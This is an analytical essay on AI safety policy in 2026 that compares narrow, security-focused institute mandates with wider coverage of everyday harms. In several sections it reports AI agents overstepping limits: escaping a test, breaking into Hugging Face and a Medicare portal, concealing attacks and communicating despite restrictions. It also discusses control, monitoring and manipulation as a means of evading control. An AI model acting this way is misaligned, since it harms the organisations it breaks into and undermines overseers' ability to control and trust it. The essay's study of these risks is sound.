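For most of the following year the US government left CAISI's voluntary testing as it was. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a group of trusted partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve then called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, raised the idea of licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

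President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government up to 90 days' advance access to the most capable models, but he pulled it at the last minute. He did not want to do anything that might reduce the country's lead over China, and technology executives opposed the draft. On 2 June he signed a softer version, which reduced the maximum to 30 days.

The order has three main parts:

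- Federal agencies must strengthen their own defences against AI-assisted attacks.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

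The early access scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids agencies from treating it as a licensing system. CSIS doubts that the scheme will change much, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI to test their models before release.

The order also covers fewer kinds of risk than California's SB 53 or CAISI's own duties, because only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify as "covered". The government would have to learn about that danger through CAISI's voluntary tests.

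Security specialists also had doubts about whether the order would work. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren describes it as an attempt to give defenders a head start over attackers. He points out that finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. School districts and water treatment plants struggle to install fixes, and many are more vulnerable to basic lapses than to anything an AI might discover. Vinh Nguyen, writing in the same piece, thinks the hardest task will be deciding which models to cover, because a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone may become a potent weapon once connected to other software. Too narrow a definition will let dangerous models escape review, while too broad a one will require more qualified reviewers than are available.

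Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* argues for the wide scope. The order contains no binding requirements on privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, labour or discrimination. Developers do not have to publish safety evaluations, explain automated decisions or report failures unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does not require even an unclassified summary of the results.

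The argument that California's SB 53 need not cover every harm if other laws do is weaker when used to excuse a federal cybersecurity order from protecting consumers. The administration has told CAISI to resist foreign rules that it considers burdensome, and Biometric Update sees the order as a cue to lawmakers who would ban states from regulating how people use AI. If the federal government leaves everyday harms to others and also opposes their rules, fewer bodies are left to deal with those harms.

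A presidential memorandum three days later did include some protections, though only for AI in national security work. Such systems must not censor speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out unlawful surveillance, and agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly break the policy. Nobody can enforce these protections against the government in court. "Bias" in the memorandum means favouring a political viewpoint, whereas Birtwistle was worried about systems that treat some groups of people unfairly.

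### What the British institute studies now

The British institute continued to work on social effects after it changed its name. AISI's page about its work lists seven examples of its research areas, two of which are social. Human Influence covers how people could use AI to change others' views and reduce their autonomy. Societal Resilience covers how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI. A 2026 AISI job advertisement described the Human Influence team's work more broadly, as measuring the effects of frontier models on their users to identify risks to "human agency and wellbeing".

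The team has done much of this work. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the institute, presented findings from nearly 100,000 people who interacted with AI systems. Gausen reported that frontier models are better than humans at deception, and that people in longer studies came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

The institute's research board also approved the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In four studies, software randomly assigned each participant to a written conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

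Research on emotional reliance is even closer to the everyday harms that supporters of the wide scope describe. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with relationship-avoiding AI. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more, but the benefit wore off over repeated sessions and long-term wellbeing did not improve. This is consistent with the pattern Gausen described.

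The institute also pays for outside work on such questions. AISI chose four priorities for its research on societal resilience, including emotional dependence on AI companions and "critical overreliance" on AI in systems such as energy grids. It said it chose risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that researchers can feasibly track and reduce. It is funding a laboratory at Trinity College Dublin to study how the design of companion apps shapes users' feelings and behaviour, according to Engineers Ireland's *TCD AI Accountability Lab secures big UK grant to investigate potential risks*. Another grant supported Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), on the risk that chatbots and AI companions draw people into extremism. Less than two months after the renaming, AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced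 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on.

The 2023 remit named six kinds of societal impact. The institute's list of posts and research areas shows what became of each one.

| Societal impact in the 2023 remit | Examples of the institute's work since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Psychological impacts | A study of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user); grants on companion apps |
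| Manipulation and persuasion | Large experiments on how AI persuades people |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | A study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters |
| Privacy harms | One joint test that covered leaks of sensitive information |
| Biased outputs and reasoning | None listed |
| Systemic discrimination | None listed |

About half of the wider agenda therefore survived, mostly the work on what happens when people talk to chatbots. The institute does much less on harm to people who never use the AI, such as a family that a scoring program wrongly flags for fraud. Its scope plausibly still includes the suicidal user from the earlier hard cases, but it no longer covers the wrongly refused welfare claim.

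One reason may be that influence over people is also a security question. The institute lists "manipulating humans" among the abilities that could help an AI system evade control when it describes its research on autonomy. Research on persuasion therefore helps in studying loss of control as well as propaganda and lonely users, whereas research on biased welfare decisions has no similar use in security.

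Social research is still a small part of what the institute publishes. It lists 41 posts for 2026 up to 26 October, and only two are labelled "Human Influence". One found that the phrasing of a question affects how sycophantic a model is, and the other tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. About a dozen posts cover cyberattacks or cyber defence. A few others relate to society but don't have the label, including a pilot study of productivity at work and a partnership on synthetic voices.

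These counts are a rough guide. They leave out academic papers such as the one on persuasion, and AISI says it cannot publish some of its research because it is sensitive, which probably hides more security work than social research. But the counts show no drop in social research after the renaming. The same list has one post labelled "Human Influence" from 2024, two from 2025 (both after the renaming), and two from the first ten months of 2026.

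### Doubts about the institute in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, politicians were asking whether the British institute had enough power to do even the security work, a concern that had replaced the earlier main complaint, that it ignored bias. The institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but no legal right to see a company's models.

This became a practical problem in September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that the White House had reportedly asked the leading companies to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute depends on companies to give it access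 voluntarily, and the episode showed that their own government can ask them to stop.

Members of Parliament were also losing patience. Onwurah asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute also had to explain an incident in one of its own cyber tests, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

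Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective, but that it should rely less on early access to frontier models. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to lead research on problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They accept that helping to build the industry would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. This would differ from the change Birtwistle wanted, because neither proposal would necessarily restore work on bias or discrimination.

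The day after their article appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. The committee found ten gaps in the British system. Most concern powers over frontier models, but the first is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

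On 29 November the institute's two directors sent the prime minister the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". It attributes to the letter the remark that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent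 months", but in the transcript those words are Burnham's.

None of these passages mentions an attacker, so they are about safety in the engineers' sense, even though they come from an institute with "Security" in its name. Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also told the committee of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take services offline. The institute's remit covers such an attack, but if the department's own software wrongly refused people's benefit claims, the institute would leave the problem to other regulators.

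## The case for putting catastrophic and security risks first

Ministers gave only brief reasons for moving the British and American institutes towards security. The full argument for the narrow scope has five premises, and many of its supporters rely on just one or two of them:

1. The worst outcomes from AI would harm far more people than everyday failures do.
2. Nobody could reverse some of those outcomes.
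3. Fewer people work on these risks, and fewer laws address them.
4. Governments have classified knowledge and legal powers that nobody else has.
5. A short agenda keeps the support of rival parties and gives researchers definite technical problems.

Size, permanence and neglect are reasons for anyone, including a charity or a university, to work on catastrophic risks. The arguments about state powers and political support apply mainly to public bodies. Someone can therefore think the field as a whole should do more about catastrophes without thinking a government's safety institute should work only on them.

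### How large the losses could be

The argument from size compares expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills 10 million people in the next ten years. The expected loss is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 lives. Suppose also that bad medical advice from deployed systems kills 5,000 people a year, or 50,000 over the same decade. The pandemic's expected death toll is then twice as high, even though the pandemic probably won't happen.

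If the chance of the pandemic is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 10,000 lives, and the medical advice is five times as bad.

| Invented case | Chance over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, high estimate | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Pandemic, break-even estimate | 0.5% | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Pandemic, low estimate | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |
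| Bad medical advice | Already happening | 5,000 a year | 50,000 |

The obvious objection is that ranking catastrophic risks above present-day harms depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses burn every year, but there are no past AI-enabled pandemics to count. Two sensible experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

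To put the medical advice clearly first, a sceptic has to be fairly confident that the risk of a pandemic is very low, not just unsure about it. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should use their average, 0.55%, which gives 55,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the medical advice causes. Even someone evenly torn between a 1% risk and no risk at all should expect 50,000 deaths, the same number as the medical advice causes.

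But the same arithmetic is easy to abuse. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a one in 160,000 chance of it would match the medical advice. No evidence available today could distinguish that chance from one in 16 million, so whoever chose the number would in effect decide which risk ranked higher. The argument is much more convincing when the probability is based on something people can test.

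Expected losses also don't show how much anyone can reduce them. Suppose a research programme would cut the chance of the pandemic by a twentieth. At the 1% estimate, that would save 5,000 lives on average. If the same money would prevent a fifth of the deaths from bad medical advice, it would save 10,000. The money would then be better spent on the smaller problem, even if the high estimate is correct.

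Supporters of the narrow scope have some reasons not to set the probability of catastrophe close to zero. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that AI could cause a catastrophe without matching people at everything. A malicious expert might need only a model that is very good at biology. But Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that attackers using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons need physical materials as well as information, and have to avoid detection while they obtain and use them. Such attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks are common.

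### What happened in 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks is much better than it was a year ago. The British institute AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a weakness for the models to find. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

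The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

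AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would run into the safeguards. That protection may not last long, because anyone can download open models, and people can sometimes remove their safeguards. In July, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) put open models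 three to six months behind OpenAI's best.

AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026, although nobody had told them to. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose those two until months later.

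Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one incident from documents tabled in parliament by the Australian government. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through old test and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

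OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

These incidents show that agents can get out of their developers' control and that developers can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence of how bad the consequences will be, because the known damage has been small.

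In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Once a fix is installed on a computer, attackers can't use that flaw against it. But Horne also warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale.

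British officials changed their assessment within about ten weeks. On 22 September Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the position on 3 November, when Horne warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC announced three weeks later that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It added that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

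This evidence makes a serious AI-assisted cyberattack much more plausible, but it doesn't do the same for the pandemic in the invented example. The largest death tolls in arguments for the narrow scope usually come from pandemics or from AI that permanently escapes control. A supporter could reply that the experts who built Zero Energy expected it to last longer, and that if experts can be that wrong about hacking, we should be less comfortable with low estimates for biology. The evidence therefore supports a wider range of estimates for biological risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

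### Harm that nobody can undo

The second premise would also justify OpenAI's 2025 test for "instantaneous or irremediable" risks. Societies have made most technologies safer through trial and error, as when a welfare office restores wrongly refused payments and fixes its program. Trial and error works poorly for a virus that spreads between people, since there may be no second try, and a developer that releases a dangerous open model can't take back the copies. On this view, even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster deserves early attention, because little can be done afterwards.

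However, only some of the harms on the narrow agenda are irreversible. Companies can restore most hacked systems from backups, and banks can refund some victims of fraud, but a suicide is permanent. If irreversibility determined the priorities, the list would be rather different from the British institute's.

There may also be more warning than the argument assumes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that AI's dangers tend to grow continuously rather than appear all at once. Both are computer scientists known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies. They point out that the rogue agents of 2026 were bad at covering their tracks and became public knowledge while still far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was minor.

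This is a good point about agents, but warnings help only if people notice them in time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only through a retrospective search, and the Australian agency noticed nothing until it read the company's email. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. A biological attack might give no small-scale warning, because the first successful one could itself be catastrophic.

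### Who else is working on these risks

An extra researcher usually achieves more on a problem that few people are studying. Supporters of the narrow scope can say that most US state AI laws deal with everyday harms, while laws about catastrophe are few and recent. Barak argues that security gets too little attention because a software flaw costs its developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time security staff.

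The claim that catastrophic and security risks are neglected is weaker than it was in 2023, though. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Cybersecurity was a large profession long before chatbots. The institute has dropped bias from its remit, and it isn't clear that any public body in Britain now tests frontier models for bias before release. Someone choosing problems only by how neglected they are might therefore work on bias instead.

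Catastrophic risks can still be neglected even if many people and laws address them, because those efforts may achieve little. California's SB 53 mostly makes developers publish and report things, and the American scheme for early access to models is voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known techniques would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that AI companies had put too little emphasis on using them. If the companies with the most money and expertise hadn't prioritised these techniques, then controlling AI agents is still neglected. It is harder to argue that cyber defence in general is neglected. Everyday harms can also be neglected despite the laws that address them, since a law against discrimination does little for someone who never learns that software rejected them.

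### What only governments know and can do

A university can study biased hiring software with public data, but it can't see intelligence about which criminal groups are using AI, and it would struggle to decide safely how much to publish about a model's knowledge of weapons. The Zero Energy test depended on the state. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, and specialists from an intelligence agency reviewed the range. AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. An institute with this kind of access should arguably use it for work that nobody else can do.

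Governments have unique powers over everyday harms as well as security risks. Only the government can open the records of its own welfare software, and it can order a department to stop using a faulty program tomorrow. A state that wrongly accuses families of fraud has better access to the evidence than any outsider, but also a motive to keep it private. Governments' unique powers over security risks are therefore a reason for them to work on security, but not a reason for their safety institutes to work on little else.

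Secrecy also creates risks. Barak worries about governments using AI for mass surveillance or to target political opponents, and about measures that restrict the best models to a chosen few. He accepts some restrictions for safety but wants them to address "specific measurable risks". He also wants the press, the courts and legislators to have strong AI so they can monitor the government.

A defender of the narrow scope can cite the British ministers' division of labour, in which existing regulators handle everyday harms, and add that giving every regulator a team with security clearances would be impractical. This argument depends on the regulators doing their part, and a safety institute could still pass on what it finds about bias in models it is already examining.

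### Keeping the agenda short

The political argument is that a safety programme can't do much if each new government abolishes it. The United States shows this risk most clearly. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety regulation, and the American institute was facing possible job cuts, as Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports. The institute survived under a new name with duties centred on national security. This suggests that work on weapons and cyberattacks was easier to defend to that administration than work on discrimination, though it doesn't prove that a wider remit would have ended the institute.

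Security risks also give researchers more definite questions to study. A team can test whether a model breaks into a network and compare the result with earlier ones. Fairness has no equally simple test, partly because people disagree about what it requires.

But work on some present-day harms is also popular. The renamed British institute took on child sexual abuse images, and Anthropic's draft federal bill did not override state child safety laws. Both examples suggest that politicians will support work on more than catastrophes. Many everyday failures are also easy to measure, such as whether a model leaks private information or gives dangerous medical advice. The argument from focus is strongest against the most contested parts of the wide scope and gives little reason to exclude the rest.

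The security label hasn't kept AI safety out of politics, as President Trump showed when he withdrew his first order on frontier AI at the last minute. An agenda limited to catastrophic and security risks may still be easier to defend than a broader one, but supporters can't promise that it will be politically safe. There is a separate dispute over whether it also draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

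### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

People who want to put security first disagree about what it requires. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe.

Many AI safety researchers saw the 2026 incidents as failures of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says the incidents show that even the leading companies cannot guarantee alignment in every situation. Cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed the companies' failure to take basic precautions, and might say that this explains the incidents without a new theory of AI behavior.

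There is evidence for both views. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means, which fits the specialists' diagnosis. But some of OpenAI's agents also communicated with one another despite restrictions, and those that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal the attack. The specialists had also seen no new milestone in AI's hacking ability, but that position is harder to maintain after the December results on a well-defended network.

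Barak's essay, written before most of the details came out, suggests that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misunderstand a task or go about it in an unacceptable way, but don't secretly pursue a different goal. The Medicare agent seems to fit, since its task was to research medical spending and it went much too far to get the data. So do the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. If Barak is right, developers can still use AI systems to monitor one another, because the monitor and the agent won't conspire. He doesn't rule out that more capable models will secretly pursue different goals, and says developers should keep checking for this throughout training.

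Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI did not protect its systems adequately and that this was mainly a security failure. They also agree with the safety researchers that the problem is urgent and that old methods won't be enough as agents improve. They would put additional money into *control* before alignment. Control means methods that limit what an agent can do even if its aims are wrong. They want more research on control, tools that make the known techniques easy to use, and changes inside companies so that people use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

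They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and argue that people should identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They treat hacking as the urgent danger because agents can do it on their own, and also name biological risks and military AI. The weakness of this approach is that it protects only against dangers somebody has thought of. They say their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

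The liability proposal also doesn't fit neatly within a scope limited to catastrophic and security risks. If a company must pay for what its agents do, it must presumably pay when an agent deletes a small firm's accounts as well as when one attacks a power grid.

The two communities also disagree about who will benefit from AI hacking. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI favours attackers for now because organisations can't yet rely on autonomous defences. Barak expects it to favour defenders eventually, since AI can make bug fixing cheap and give a small charity round-the-clock security staff. These forecasts are compatible, since Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, but they lead to different policies. If the attackers' advantage is temporary, governments should concentrate on getting good tools to defenders quickly, and restricting models mostly gives defenders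 more time.

### Whether a security focus weakens safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025) raise an objection that should worry even people who care only about security. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race with China has led governments to rush AI into military use, and that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods that go by the same names.

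In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Under the strictest of four standard grades, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have proposed safety cases which argue that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but these don't define catastrophe or give a failure rate. A model could meet that standard and still misidentify military targets every day. Khlaaf and West similarly object that general tests of a model's capabilities do not show whether it is fit for a specific military job.

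They think this makes a country less secure. Each commercial model in a military system gives adversaries something new to attack, for example by tampering with the data or software it depends on. The US Navy's chief information officer has warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

Khlaaf and West also question who sets the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let the public and its representatives decide which to accept. He associated autocracies with weighing accidents simply in proportion to their expected harm. The calculation with the invented pandemic works that way, but so does adding up thousands of small harms.

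Starr's own approach would compare each risk with a limit, without ranking the two. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Suppose all the deaths in the invented example occur in a country of 50 million. The medical advice kills 100 people per million each year, exactly Starr's limit. The pandemic averages 200 per million each year at the high estimate and 20 at the low one. At the high estimate, a government using this limit would have to act on the pandemic and also keep deaths from the medical advice from rising.

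After the breaches of 2026 and the results on Zero Energy, AI hacking is no longer well described as speculative and hard to verify. Khlaaf and West describe concerns about AI's autonomy and dangerous capabilities that way, and their objection is out of date in this respect. General capability tests have proved useful for finding out what an attacker could do with a model.

Khlaaf and West's argument about reliability still holds, because a model that is good at breaking into networks may not be able to run one safely. Some supporters of catastrophe prevention share this concern. The Center for AI Policy warns that malfunctions in electricity grids, financial markets or on the battlefield could be devastating even if nobody misuses the AI. Anyone who accepts this argument but wants AI safety to have a narrow scope would therefore have to include ordinary failures of deployed systems, at least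 where the army or a power company relies on them.

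## The case for treating harms from deployed systems as safety failures

Supporters of the wide scope want AI safety to cover ordinary failures of deployed systems that hurt people, not only failures of systems that an army or a power company relies on. Their argument has four premises. Deployed systems already do serious harm. Much of that harm comes from faults in design, testing or oversight, which people in aviation or medicine would call safety problems. Existing laws and regulators don't deal with it well enough. Developers can learn things from actual harm that they can't learn from imagining it. The last premise may appeal even to people who care only about catastrophes.

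### How strong the evidence is overall

People who make this case often cite a survey, a lawsuit and a bombing together, although these support very different claims. A system *causes* a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It *contributes* if it made the harm worse or more likely alongside other causes. A *correlation* means only that use of the system and the harm tend to occur together. If lonely people talk to chatbots more than others do, loneliness and chatbot use will be correlated even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

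The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence of harm from AI-generated media robust, but they have only limited systematic data on how common or severe that harm is. They also report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing lonelier and seeing less of other people.

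The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves broader concerns to others, including a new United Nations panel, and so omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. The omission is not evidence that biased decisions are rare or harmless.

### Chatbots and mental illness

The best evidence that chatbots have hurt particular people comes from psychiatric records. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use, according to Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*. The most common problem was worsened delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks chatbots strengthen delusions because they tend to agree with the user's beliefs.

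Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but this isn't a rate of harm, because many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot and doctors who don't ask about chatbots won't record anything about them. Østergaard thinks the true number is much higher, though he accepts that some of the increase over time comes from staff paying more attention.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to one, so a cruder count that included them would have doubled the total. In 18 of the AI psychosis cases, the AI had mainly amplified a condition the patient already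 had. Most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that GPT-4o caused them.

Both sets of records support contribution, as judged by clinicians. They don't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

For the general population, the evidence is mostly correlational. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people online. About 32% of daily AI users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms. The link held for personal use but not for work or school use. The researchers consider their results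 "equally consistent" with depressed people turning to AI more often. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI overall, though those who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms.

Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The effect was tiny. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation more intense than average would, by this route, end up about 0.03 standard deviations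 lower in well-being. The same follow-up survey measured both well-being and time with other people, so unhappiness may have led people to go out less, rather than the other way round.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. This is decent evidence that a few weeks with a companion does the average person little harm. But the trial can't rule out serious harm to one person in a thousand, because a group of 183 would probably not include anyone like that.

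People have also sued over harms they attribute to chatbots. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a lawsuit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. All of these are allegations. Chat logs in such cases can establish what the chatbot wrote, which is more than most surveys can do, but a court still has to decide how much that contributed to the harm.

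### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate that people often cite as a measure of harm. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Applying the old rate to the new total gives

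0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people a week.

This figure is rough because the rate is almost a year older than the total, and the total may include people who use OpenAI's other products. Multiplying it by 52 would overstate the yearly figure, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

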